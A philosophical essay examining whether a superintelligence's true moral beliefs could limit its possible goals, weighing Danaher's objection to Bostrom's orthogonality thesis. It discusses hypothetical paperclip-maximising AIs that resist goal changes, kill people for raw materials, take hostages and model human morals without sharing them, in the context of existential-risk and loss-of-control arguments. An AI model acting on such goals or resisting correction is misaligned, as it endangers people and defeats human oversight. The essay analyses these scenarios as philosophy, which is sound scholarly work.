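# The motivating belief objection: whether what a superintelligence believes could limit the goals it can have

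## The orthogonality thesis and the objection to it

The motivating belief objection is an argument against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake). According to the objection, great intelligence brings certain true beliefs, above all beliefs about right and wrong, and these beliefs motivate anyone who holds them, so there are some goals that a superintelligent machine could not have. The name comes from John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), a blog post about a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

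The orthogonality thesis is one of two premises in the standard argument that AI could end the human species, as Müller and Cannon (2021) reconstruct it in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. The other premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. If intelligence by itself ruled out bad goals, the orthogonality thesis would be false.

### What the thesis claims

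Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. The paper also contains an early version of what philosophers call the paperclip maximiser, an example used in the debate ever since. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose sole goal is "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible". It resists every attempt to change that goal and converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

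The thesis dates from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which uses each of its terms in a narrow sense. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A paperclip maximiser is intelligent in this sense to the extent that it can estimate how many paperclips each plan would yield and find a plan that yields many. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that this skill has little to do with caring about paperclips. If aliens credibly offered humanity a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake would have to answer the same factual questions, and Yudkowsky sees no reason why it should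 answer them less well.

An agent can be intelligent in this sense whether or not its goal is reasonable. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, gives the example of a person whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. Many philosophers would call such a person irrational, but economists generally would not, provided that the person ranks the options consistently and acts on the ranking. Bostrom's view of intelligence is close to the economists' view of rationality, but also includes great skill at getting what one wants. He borrows his own example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains normally, except for those that fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and claims only that the man could still be intelligent, since he may be a superb planner.

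Bostrom doesn't formally define "final goal", but the distinction between final and instrumental goals is familiar. The paperclip maximiser's final goal is to make paperclips, which it pursues for its own sake. Buying steel, earning money and staying switched on are instrumental goals, and it will drop any of them if it finds a better way to make paperclips.

Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a goal of one's choosing. Arbital's wording, "there exists at least one possible agent" of the kind in question, allows for many designs that could never pursue paperclips. Defenders often make a second claim, about what is likely to be built in practice. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,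 makes both claims. It says that a superintelligence could in principle pursue any ultimate goal, and that in practice current methods can produce machines with an enormous variety of goals. The practical claim needs separate evidence about how engineers train machines.

### The exceptions its defenders admit

The words "more or less" allow for exceptions, and Bostrom lists several. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for very complex motives. An agent may also need a certain amount of processing power before a set of motives can guide its decisions and so count as its own. A mind that can rewrite itself and badly wants to be stupid "might not remain intelligent for very long". Only the last exception limits what a superintelligence could want. Since Bostrom allows incompatibilities between intelligence and motives at low levels of intelligence, Danaher asks whether there might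 be others at high levels.

Armstrong defends the thesis at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence*, but says more bluntly that, "taken literally", it "is false". This is partly because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. It is hard to see how an agent would have become intelligent if it wanted to be much less efficient, or wanted to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. Another example is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. A Gödel statement is, roughly, a true sentence that a given system of reasoning cannot prove, so the target changes each time the agent improves. Other goals are too complex to use. If writing the goal down takes five planets' worth of material, or if the agent needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is, it will not function as an intelligent being on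 any reasonable scale.

Armstrong defends a restricted version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal has a feasible complexity and does not intrinsically refer to the agent's intelligence. He focuses on high intelligence because one can always make an agent less intelligent. His thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goal could exist, and he does not try to show that an agent could move freely between them.

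In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) take "more or less" to refer to what one should typically expect to be possible, and they distinguish two versions of the thesis. Under the strong version, more or less any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any given environment, while under the weak version, each such pairing is possible in at least one environment. Their counterexamples depend on the agent's environment, so they count only against the strong version.

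None of this rules out the goal of making paperclips, because that goal can be stated in one line and does not mention intelligence. Müller and Cannon take Bostrom's phrase "more or less" to cover paradoxes, such as goals that imply reducing one's own intelligence. If they are right, he did not intend the phrase to exclude goals on moral grounds. An exception for goals that are seriously wrong to pursue would differ in kind from these exceptions and be far larger.

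### Danaher's argument of 2012

Critics have raised several objections to the thesis, most of which do not depend on motivating beliefs. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic, arguing that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Müller and Cannon argue that a generally intelligent agent would be able to reflect on its goals and might revise them. The motivating belief objection can accept Bostrom's thin definition of intelligence. It starts from an agent that is very good at prediction and planning, and tries to show that what the agent would come to believe would limit its goals.

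Bostrom raises the idea himself, in a sentence, as something that a theory of motivation might help him to answer. Danaher turned it into an argument with premises, which runs as follows in slightly shortened form:

1. The more intelligent an agent is, the more accurate its beliefs, moral beliefs included.
2. An agent with accurate moral beliefs has a motive to act on them.
3. So a more intelligent agent is more likely to act as accurate moral beliefs direct.
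4. Accurate moral beliefs forbid an agent some goals, allow it others and require still others.
5. So a more intelligent agent is "more likely to be prevented from having certain final goals".

According to the objection, a paperclip maximiser that grew more intelligent would get better at ethics as well as at metallurgy and economics. At some point it would work out that killing people for the iron in their blood is wrong, and this would give it a motive to spare them. Because unlimited paperclip production conflicts with accurate moral beliefs, the machine would become less likely to keep that goal as it became smarter.

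Danaher finds much of this sensible. It seems to him almost true by definition that beliefs become more accurate as intelligence rises, because nobody can reason well from means to ends while being wrong about the world. The claim that moral beliefs forbid some goals seems to follow from what morality is, although he allows that accurate moral beliefs might permit everything. He finds the "obvious flaw" in the premise that moral beliefs motivate, which many philosophers reject.

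The form of the argument also has problems, which would remain even if every premise were true. One is that it treats forbidding a goal as preventing an agent from having it. A speed limit forbids driving at a hundred miles an hour, but drivers can still do it. Similarly, if an accurate moral belief forbids a goal, the goal is wrong to have or to pursue, but a further premise is needed to show that the agent can't have it. The argument also assumes that an agent with a motive will act on it. Someone who believes that she ought to visit her aunt, and has some inclination to go, may stay at home because she has a stronger inclination to watch the football.

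Danaher's 2012 conclusion is about what is likely, but the orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. A single possible superintelligence that wants only paperclips is enough to make the thesis true of paperclips. To refute it, a critic has to show that no such agent could exist above some level of intelligence. Danaher's conclusion allows for many such agents, so long as they become rarer as intelligence rises. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, makes the same point about a related argument, that systems that become superintelligent would by default pick up moral abilities along the way. That argument's conclusion is strictly compatible with the thesis, though Dung grants that one might still say it conflicts with the spirit of the thesis, since it would undermine the case for existential risk. The same is true of Danaher's conclusion, because anyone deciding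 whether to build a superintelligence would like to know that paperclip maximisers are rare, even if they are possible.

### The restatement of 2014

Two years later, in a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Danaher put the objection more strongly. In this version, some true beliefs are "necessarily motivating", meaning that an agent that believes a certain fact has a motive to act in one way and no motive to act in certain others. More intelligent agents also have more true beliefs. Danaher concludes that there are goals a superintelligence "must have" and others that "it cannot have".

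This conclusion contradicts the thesis, but it does not follow from the premises. A machine can keep gaining true beliefs without limit, about the tensile strength of wire for example, and never gain the ones that motivate. The objector would also need to show that every agent above some level of intelligence holds those particular beliefs.

The clause about having no motive to act in other ways is also important. If a belief removed every motive that conflicted with it, a superintelligence would lose its paperclip goal as soon as it acquired the belief. Few philosophers who think that moral judgements motivate claim anything so strong. Their view, internalism, is that judging an act to be morally required necessarily brings some motivation to do it. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) links a sincere moral judgement to "at least a minimal motivation". A mind can have a minimal motivation alongside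 a much stronger opposing one, so a critic of Bostrom needs a stronger claim than internalism.

The 2014 statement of the objection does not mention morality, but Danaher then combines it with moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks. If so, there are moral truths for a machine to discover, and they are the same for every machine, whatever its goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, shows how, without this assumption, the truth of an evaluative claim can depend on the agent's goal. Müller and Cannon had imagined a superintelligent player of the board game Go and asked why it should not realise that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström answers that for an agent whose only goal is to win at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing everyone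 would not reduce its wins, the claim is false for that agent, and a superintelligence would be unlikely to believe it. A realist can reply that "wrong", at least, means the same thing whatever the agent's goal, and that a Go player can find out what is wrong just as a human can.

Moral realism alone is not enough for the objection to succeed, though. Häggström points out that any sufficiently intelligent agent must also be able to learn the moral truth, and that learning it must compel the agent to act accordingly. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but he concedes that if it were true, most of his own reasons for expecting a paperclip maximiser to keep its goal would fail. The compulsion it requires is much stronger than the minimal motivation of ordinary internalism.

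Realism may not be the only source of the truths the objection needs. Danaher mentions in 2012 that his doctoral work argued for a constructivist theory, on which moral facts are built from the basic constituents of practical or instrumental rationality. If that theory is correct, the skill by which Bostrom defines intelligence might already include what moral facts are built from. Danaher does not develop this suggestion into a version of the objection.

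### The argument in four links

Including its unstated steps, the objection depends on four claims. For example, the belief might be that it is wrong to kill people for paperclips, and the goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible by any means.

1. Every agent above some level of instrumental intelligence acquires the belief.
2. The belief moves whoever holds it, without help from a separate desire.
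3. The motive that the belief supplies beats the agent's existing goal wherever the two conflict.
4. The existing goal then gives way, or else no agent with the belief could have held that goal to begin with.

If all four links necessarily hold, no possible agent above that level has the goal, and the orthogonality thesis is false for that goal. If they only usually hold, the result is a version of the 2012 conclusion, and it is weaker than it may sound. Suppose each link holds nine times out of ten, given that the earlier ones have held. The whole chain then holds about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66) and fails for roughly a third of the machines.

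A goal might be outweighed without being removed. Suppose a machine wants to make paperclips but also has a moral motive that wins every conflict. The machine spares every human being, which rules out many choices, but it still wants paperclips and makes them from asteroids that nobody has a claim to. Whether the machine can be described this way depends partly on what a goal is. Häggström takes an AI's goal to be whatever the AI acts towards achieving, and on that view a goal that was outweighed every time would hardly count as a goal. If goals are instead standing states of mind, like a smoker's craving years after quitting, a goal could be outweighed every time and still exist.

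The second half of the fourth link is also stronger than the first. Suppose a paperclip maximiser becomes superintelligent on Monday, forms the belief on Tuesday and drops its goal on Wednesday. A superintelligence with that goal still existed for two days, so the example is consistent with Armstrong's restricted thesis, which concerns only whether such combinations can exist. The critic would have found another dynamical constraint, like the one on the mind that wants to be stupid. To show that the combination could never exist, the critic needs the second half of the link, on which the belief and the goal exclude each other from the start. The critic also needs the mind to have the belief by the time it becomes superintelligent.

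Each of Bostrom's replies challenges one step of the objection. On the Humean theory of motivation, belief never motivates without a desire, so holding the belief would not be enough to move an agent. If an agent had standing desires of "overriding strength", as Bostrom suggests it might, the belief could create a new motive without that motive winning. Danaher was unsure in 2012 where this second reply belonged and tentatively treated it as a rebuttal of the premise that accurate moral beliefs motivate, but it clearly belongs under the separate step that the new motive wins. The other two replies challenge the claim that every such agent acquires the motivating beliefs. Arbitrarily high intelligence might not include them, or a mind might be so alien that it has no clear counterpart of beliefs or desires and so could not hold them.

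These replies do not directly address the fourth link. For that link, Bostrom argues later in the same paper that an agent normally has reason to protect its final goals from change, and Danaher (2014) takes him to suppose that a superintelligence's final goals could be "dynamically stable" as well as overwhelming. Bostrom does not need every reply to succeed, because he can defend the thesis for paperclips if just one link fails in one possible superintelligence with the paperclip goal. His critic needs all four links to hold in every possible superintelligence.

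## Whether greater intelligence brings true moral beliefs

The objection's first premise is that every agent above some level of instrumental intelligence acquires the motivating belief. Suppose that there are objective moral truths, that one of them is that killing people for paperclips is wrong, and that nobody could believe this without having some motive not to do it. Even then, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser would escape the objection if it never came to believe that such killing is wrong.

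### A missing faculty

Bostrom grants for the sake of argument that any fully rational agent would comprehend the objective moral facts, and that comprehending them would motivate it. He thinks an agent could still have "impeccable instrumental rationality" but lack some other faculty needed either for full rationality or for comprehending the moral facts. He doesn't name the faculty. Some realists would probably say it is moral intuition, and others the capacity to feel pain.

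A chemist with no sense of smell can be excellent at chemistry, and she can find out whether milk has gone off by asking a friend or using a sensor. A superintelligence without moral intuition might likewise try to learn the moral facts by studying people who have the intuition. It would then have to decide which people to trust. The chemist can check her friend's nose against a bacterial culture, but it is hard to say what the corresponding check on a moral expert would be. Bostrom also speaks of "full comprehension", which allows for something less. An agent that had read in a reliable book that killing is wrong might believe it in some sense without comprehending it in the way that motivates.

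Accepting this reply means accepting that an agent without the faculty can be highly intelligent only in pursuing goals that don't require moral knowledge. Making paperclips seems to be one such goal. But if the agent's final goal were to do whatever is morally right, it would be very bad at achieving it, however good it was at engineering, because it would have no way of finding out what is right.

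Bostrom concentrates on instrumental rationality because he wants to predict what different kinds of systems would do. A system could be very powerful without being fully rational. For example, failing to grasp some reasons would not prevent it from dismantling a city for the steel.

### What a planner has to know

In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, Danaher doubts that one can separate planning from true belief so easily. He wonders what Bostrom could mean by intelligence if it leaves out the ability to form accurate beliefs.

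A recent theorem backs Danaher up where the workings of the world are concerned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in a finite world with fixed rules, which it can observe completely and in which it can get from any state to any other. They give it goals such as reaching one state and then another, in chains of up to *n* steps, and they assume that it succeeds at each goal at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. They prove that an observer could then work out, from the agent's choices alone, roughly how its world behaves. The method is to offer the agent a goal that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways. Because the agent is competent, its choice carries information about which way is more likely to succeed, and enough such choices pin down the probability *P* that a given action will lead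 from one state to another. The error in the estimate of *P* is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error shrinks as the agent gets better at its goals or can handle longer chains. If an agent manages chains of 101 steps with at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the formula gives an error of at most about 0.075 for an event with a probability of one half. For an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the limit is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent could be acting as if the event never happened. Richens and colleagues point out that even a capable agent may not need to learn about such rare events. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that act partly at random, although the estimate is then less accurate.

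Danaher is right, then, that a good all-round planner needs many true beliefs, but the theorem covers only beliefs about which actions lead to which states. A paperclip maximiser has to know that people die if it takes the iron out of their blood. It can make these predictions without any belief about whether killing people is wrong, because the wrongness doesn't affect what happens next unless people react to it.

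Some realists would object that moral facts are natural facts, such as facts about suffering, and that a good model of the world already includes them. But the machine would represent them as facts about suffering. People knew for thousands of years that their cups held water before anyone knew that they held H₂O. Similarly, an agent could know exactly how much suffering an act would cause without believing that the act is wrong, and the belief that it is wrong is the one that is supposed to motivate the agent.

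By 2014 Danaher had more sympathy for Bostrom's reply. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* he compares it to the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument about evolution. Natural selection is a means-end process whose end is the survival of genes. Plantinga argues that nothing in this process guarantees that minds will form true beliefs, because some false beliefs might help a creature survive. Bostrom measures intelligence by how well an agent gets what it wants, and Danaher suggests that an agent might also do this without true beliefs.

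Danaher says that many philosophers reject Plantinga's argument and think evolution would favor minds that track the truth. He adds that humans would guide the early development of AI and would presumably want it to have true beliefs. But Bostrom only has to claim that a highly intelligent AI may lack true beliefs in the areas where people would want it to have them, which Danaher calls "a harder claim to defeat".

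The comparison is most convincing in this narrow form. A paperclip maximiser that is wrong about the strength of steel will lose factories. If it wrongly believes that only paperclips have value, it will lose nothing by its own standards and may even work harder. Human guidance doesn't obviously help, since engineers can test a machine's beliefs about bridges by building bridges, but can test its moral beliefs only against their own, which may be mistaken.

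### Future-Tuesday-Indifference

Bostrom and Danaher have the same disagreement about Parfit's man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit set up the case so that ignorance could not explain the man's preference. The man would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that "Tuesday" is just a name in a conventional calendar, and he agrees that he is the one who will suffer. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anybody would. Parfit calls him irrational because he prefers the worse of two pains, and the fact that it will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

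Bostrom allows that the man in Parfit's example may lack some sensitivity to "objective reason", but doesn't accept that this makes him a worse planner. Danaher finds this disappointing and calls it "a dubious definitional game". He suspects that the example works, if it does, because people who are very good at planning could not sustain such an attitude towards their future selves. If so, Bostrom can't define intelligence as skill at planning and treat the attitude as a separate matter.

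Whether skill at planning would get rid of the indifference depends on the details of the story. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that replies to the philosopher Sharon Street, distinguishes several versions. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, so he books the agonising operation on Monday, then regrets it on Tuesday and tries to get out of it. This version supports Danaher best, because a plan that the planner will try to sabotage is usually a bad plan. But a good planner would foresee the sabotage and could prevent it by paying the surgeon in advance and asking the nurses to lock the door. More skill would make the operation more likely to go ahead, which would not help his Tuesday self.

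In other versions the man is indifferent to Tuesday pain on Tuesdays too, so a planner has no conflict to manage. Street imagines Indy, whose constitution makes him detached from pain every Tuesday, much as a Buddhist monk might distance himself from the pain of hot coals. The blog post objects that Indy may not really suffer on Tuesdays, in which case he is only avoiding suffering like everyone else. It proposes a purer case, a man whose pains feel the same every day but who discounts some of them only because they fall on a "Tuesday". He would choose intense suffering on a Tuesday over moderate suffering on a Wednesday, even if experimenters were going to convince him on the Tuesday that it was Wednesday, so that he felt the pain's full force.

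The post concludes that this man is as irrational as ever, and many readers will agree. But he isn't a bad planner, since he foresees what will happen, ranks his options consistently and gets the one he prefers. He would be a terrible planner if his goal were to minimize pain over his whole life, but that isn't his goal. Danaher says he has no idea whether anyone could create a superintelligent agent with this indifference.

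Danaher is right that defining intelligence as skill at planning doesn't show that this skill ever exists without the rest of rationality. The better support for Bostrom's view is that we can describe in detail an agent that has only this skill, plans well, and is still indifferent to morality.

Philosophers often describe this difference by distinguishing two sorts of rationality. An agent is procedurally rational if it thinks in the right way, for instance by weighing the evidence and avoiding contradictions. It is substantively rational if it responds correctly to the reasons it has. The man in the pure case could be procedurally perfect, but if Parfit is right, he is substantively irrational. A realist might say he has missed the truth that next Tuesday's agony gives him a reason to avoid it, even though he knows every ordinary fact about the operation. That is a bad sign for anyone who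 hopes a superintelligence would pick up such truths while learning everything else.

### Whether reasoning leads to moral truth

A defender of the first link can reply that the same reasoning abilities work on many different subjects. Natural selection gave human beings abilities that helped them to survive and breed, and they went on to use these to prove theorems and work out what is possible. Nobody can see or touch a number, so if general reasoning can find out truths about numbers, perhaps it can find out moral truths as well. An AI clever enough to take over the world would surely know calculus and know that there can't be a married bachelor, so it would be strange if it couldn't find out moral truths too.

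On this view, the fact that people can easily imagine a superintelligent paperclip maximiser proves little. They can just as easily imagine a brilliant biologist who denies evolution, but hardly anyone expects a superintelligence to deny it.

Some recent writers take the idea seriously as a route to safe AI. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, calls it "natural alignment" when an AI comes to agree with humans because it has discovered the same moral values. She thinks this is possible, but that it would fail with machines that humans control by force. An online essay, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, defends a version of Danaher's (2012) first premise, that more intelligent agents will tend to have true moral beliefs.

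One commenter on the essay replies that a superintelligence may be more likely than a human to find the moral facts and still not find them. Perhaps every mind would find them in the limit of unlimited intelligence, but a machine only just able to disempower humanity could be far from that limit. This matters in practice because people would want the machine to have true moral beliefs before it could disempower them.

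Moral mistakes also differ from mathematical and scientific ones in how easily proof or experiment can expose them. A short proof derives a contradiction from the belief that there is a largest prime number, and the belief that some bachelors are married is already contradictory. A false theory in physics may be consistent, but it usually makes predictions that an experiment can show to be wrong. The view that only paperclips have value and that people matter only as raw material is monstrous, but nobody has derived a contradiction from it, and no experiment would come out differently if it were true.

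Better reasoning, in the procedural sense, makes an agent's beliefs more coherent. This would rule out incoherent moral views but leave a great many coherent ones, most of which are false if moral realism is true. Which of these an agent ends up with may depend on where it started. Humans start with a dislike of pain and some concern for the people around them. An agent that started with only a belief in the value of paperclips might reason carefully for a very long time and arrive at a sophisticated ethics still centered on paperclips. A moral realist can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis, and can consistently think that humans are roughly on the right track about ethics but owe this more to good starting points than to their intelligence.

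Someone who thinks that reasoning can reach further will say that this account leaves out how people sometimes reflect on a case and see something new, rather than only making their existing beliefs coherent. For example, a person who at first saw nothing wrong with Future-Tuesday-Indifference may come to see what is wrong with it. Mathematics has something similar, because coherence doesn't determine which axioms mathematicians should adopt. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, but some mathematicians think that it is still either true or false and that insight might show which.

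Mathematicians agree about theorems, but they have never agreed about the continuum hypothesis, and it is unclear whether greater intelligence would lead them to agree. If moral principles are more like axioms than theorems, success at proving theorems is little evidence that a superintelligence would find them. And if people's insight into such principles is a further ability, beyond consistency and skill at prediction, it is a good candidate for the faculty that Bostrom's agent could lack.

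Without the assumption of moral realism, more accurate beliefs might even support the orthogonality thesis, as Danaher suggested in 2012. Education encourages people to question their own assumptions and projects, and a very intelligent agent might continue this questioning until it reached nihilism and concluded that nothing is worth pursuing for its own sake. Danaher says that if nihilism is true, and if its truth becomes more apparent as intelligence increases, it would support "a kind of" orthogonality thesis, though he doesn't claim that it is true. Strictly speaking, a nihilist agent could have no ultimate goal, but it could have any lesser goal, since nihilism gives no more reason to reject one than another.

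### Predicting people and agreeing with them

Another argument is that a superintelligence would gain moral knowledge through its skill at prediction, which Bostrom himself counts as part of intelligence. People would fight a machine that was turning the world into paperclips, so the machine would have to predict their actions. Those actions depend partly on people's morals, so the machine would have to learn those morals to predict well in new situations. If moral truths motivate whoever knows them, the machine would then be unable to continue with its plan.

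This confuses knowing what other people believe to be right with believing it oneself. A historian need not believe in witches to predict how a seventeenth-century judge would treat a woman accused of witchcraft. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser could know that most people think it wrong to kill hostages, expect the police to hold their fire for that reason, and take hostages, without itself believing that killing them is wrong.

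Psychologists have found that even small children can represent beliefs they don't share. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, reviews research showing that infants first grasp that other people can want different things, then that other people can believe different things, and later that those beliefs can be false. Representing such beliefs is a normal part of understanding people, and a machine that couldn't do it would be bad at predicting them.

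The argument is stronger if people are good at discovering moral truths. Anyone predicting what a calculator will display for 4,817 × 236 has to work out the product. Similarly, if people abolished slavery partly because they came to see that it was wrong, and they will go on to discover other moral truths, then the easiest way to predict what they will conclude about a new moral question might be to work out the right answer.

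Even then, the machine could work out what follows from people's moral premises without accepting them. A physicist who knows that space is curved can still work out what Euclid would have said about the angles of a triangle. The machine could likewise reason from human premises, allow for the mistakes people usually make, and reach what is in a sense the right answer, but only as a forecast of human opinion.

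In his description of empathy in machines, Railton thinks that an artificial system could simulate another's point of view without reliving the other's feelings. It would have to model the other's internal states from behaviour and give the other's goals some weight of their own in its decisions. Prediction requires only the modelling, so a machine could be very good at predicting people and still give their goals no weight.

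One commenter on *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* says that a machine could conclude that there is an objectively privileged moral system, and that killing is wrong according to that system, and still be far from believing that killing is wrong. This is harder to accept than the point about the historian. For a realist, it is not clear what more the machine would need in order to believe that killing is wrong, unless believing it already involves caring about it in some way.

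The argument from prediction also does not apply to a machine so powerful that human resistance makes no difference to it. Such a machine could achieve its goals without studying what people think.

### Learning morality along with everything else

An agent may learn about morality as part of becoming intelligent, rather than afterwards or not at all. Railton hypothesizes a "root connection" between becoming fully responsive to evidence and becoming fully responsive to ethically relevant features of a situation, such as harm or other people's needs. If he is right, it would be hard to remove the second ability from an intelligent system without seriously damaging the rest of its intelligence.

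Much of his evidence comes from child development. By nine months, infants can tell what other people are trying to do. They learn about the world largely through other people, and an infant who refused to trust anyone without proof would never get the experience she needs to learn whom to trust. As children get better at predicting others, they learn to see a situation from other points of view, which ethical judgement also requires. Children who understand other minds better later form better relationships with their peers. Three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures resist a rule from someone in authority if they think it is unfair or does too much harm, and they give this as their reason.

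Railton finds signs of the same connection in adults. He has polled his students at the University of Michigan about imaginary runaway trolleys. In one case, the only way to save five workers is to beckon to a large man, who will step onto the track and stop the trolley with his body. In another, one can save the five by waving them off the track, but a sixth man will see the wave, step the wrong way and die. Between 60 and 70% of students say that one should not beckon, while 70 to 90% say that one should wave. Most would also trust a roommate less for having beckoned, but not for having waved. Railton infers that when his students judge an action, they draw on their general understanding of people and ask what sort of person would do it. Brain imaging supports this, since moral judgement relies heavily on a network that people also use for remembering, imagining the future and working out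 what others think.

He also cites research on psychopaths, who tend to have problems with attention and impulse control and are bad at foreseeing unpleasant consequences, including for themselves. This counts against the popular picture of the psychopath as a cold and brilliant reasoner.

None of this is very strong evidence about machines. Railton himself calls the evidence about psychopaths suggestive and says that his polls are "hardly controlled experiments". Two abilities can also fail together when neither depends on the other. A stroke may take away a person's speech and the use of her right arm because the brain areas involved are close together, but people can speak fluently without the use of their right arm. To show that intelligence depends on ethical responsiveness, one would have to show that intelligence can't develop without it. The research on psychopaths shows only that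 some people have trouble with both.

Railton himself mentions people with "Machiavellian" personalities, who may be quite intelligent by ordinary measures and do well for a long time by exploiting others. He answers that exploiting a community of people who share knowledge is different from building and sustaining one. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which would learn to drive safely much faster if they pooled their data than if each car used its data to get ahead of the others.

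This is a good point about agents that have different goals and need one another, but it is less clear that it applies to a superintelligence. A thousand copies of the same paperclip maximiser would have every reason to share their data honestly, because they would all want the same thing. They could be an exemplary scientific community and still have no concern for anyone outside it.

Social learning may also produce false moral beliefs. Greene (2017), replying to earlier work by Railton, argues that even very sophisticated learning processes can lead to intuitive moral judgements that are systematically misguided. If Greene is right, an AI could learn morality along with everything else, as children do, and still lack the true moral beliefs that the objection requires.

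*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* applies a similar idea to large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing to predict how a text will continue. Most authors write what their readers will find morally acceptable, so a model trained on their texts absorbs their values along with their knowledge. If a text begins "Killing innocent people is", the model will almost certainly continue with "wrong" or "evil". According to the paper, a model designing the most productive possible paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because the idea is so alien to what people write.

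A model that learns in this way learns what people tend to say about morality, so it will be right only to the extent that they are. If its training texts all came from a society of slave owners, it would absorb their view of slavery. The paper's example also concerns a system that imitates human writing, whereas the first link is about every possible superintelligence.

The paper does make a more general argument, which starts from the number of things an agent could do. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess could go in roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ different ways, more than there are particles in the universe. No agent can examine them all, and the real world is far less orderly than chess. An agent therefore needs a way to pick out the few relevant possibilities, which is a version of what AI researchers call the frame problem. The paper argues that values narrow the possibilities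 in this way for living things and language models, and that an intelligence without values would have far too much to consider before it could act.

This is the only one of these arguments that would apply to any intelligence if it worked. But it supports a weaker conclusion than the objection needs. An agent may well need values of some kind to guide its search, but they need not be moral values. Chess programs guide their search with estimates of how promising a position is, based on factors like the pieces left on the board and the safety of the king. A paperclip maximiser would need a similar way to estimate which plans tend to lead to more paperclips, and it could learn that from experience with factories.

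Railton does not claim that intelligence and morality are connected in every possible case. Dung considers his argument strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since it would make an amoral superintelligence unlikely but not impossible. Dung adds that a system able to reason about morality may still lack a moral goal. The likelihood of an amoral superintelligence would depend on how people bring the system up. Railton hopes that superintelligent machines would see that humans are more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder", especially if people had let the machines grow up socially. But a company could instead train a machine in isolation, on physics and engineering, and reward it only for the number of paperclips it makes. The evidence about children and psychopaths does not rule out such a machine becoming superintelligent.

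## Beliefs that would motivate anyone who holds them

Suppose a superintelligent paperclip maximiser comes to believe that it is wrong to kill the people of a town for the iron in their blood. According to the second link of the objection, this belief gives the machine a motive to spare them, even if nothing it already wanted did. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether any belief can do this, and most of them have had human beings in mind.

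### Belief, desire and direction of fit

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his list, he has bought the wrong things, but if they don't match the detective's record, the record is wrong. A belief is like the record, because it ought to change when it doesn't match the world. A desire is like the list, because the person who has it tries to make the world match it. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

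In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor with a description of what beliefs and desires do. Roughly, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when its holder has a perception that it is not so. A desire that it be so tends to survive that perception and disposes its holder to make it so. For example, a paperclip maximiser might believe that a warehouse contains a thousand paperclips and want it to contain a thousand. If it looks through a camera and counts nine hundred, it will stop believing that there are a thousand, but it will still want a thousand and make another hundred.

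Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that this definition doesn't work. An experienced driver on a hot road sees what look like puddles but still believes that the road is dry. A fair-weather fan wants her team to win, but stops wanting it when the team begins to lose. Smith could answer the puddle example by saying that a belief disappears only when its holder believes the contrary appearance, but he would then be using the idea of belief to explain what belief is. People can usually tell beliefs from desires without a definition, but one of the most influential arguments that beliefs can't motivate depends on a sharp distinction between the two.

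### The Humean theory of motivation

David Hume wrote that reason is "the slave of the passions". The theory of motivation named after him, the Humean theory, holds that a belief can motivate someone only in combination with a desire. For example, someone who believes that an antibiotic will cure her infection may feel no inclination to take it if she doesn't want to get better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) suggests that this is still the dominant view.

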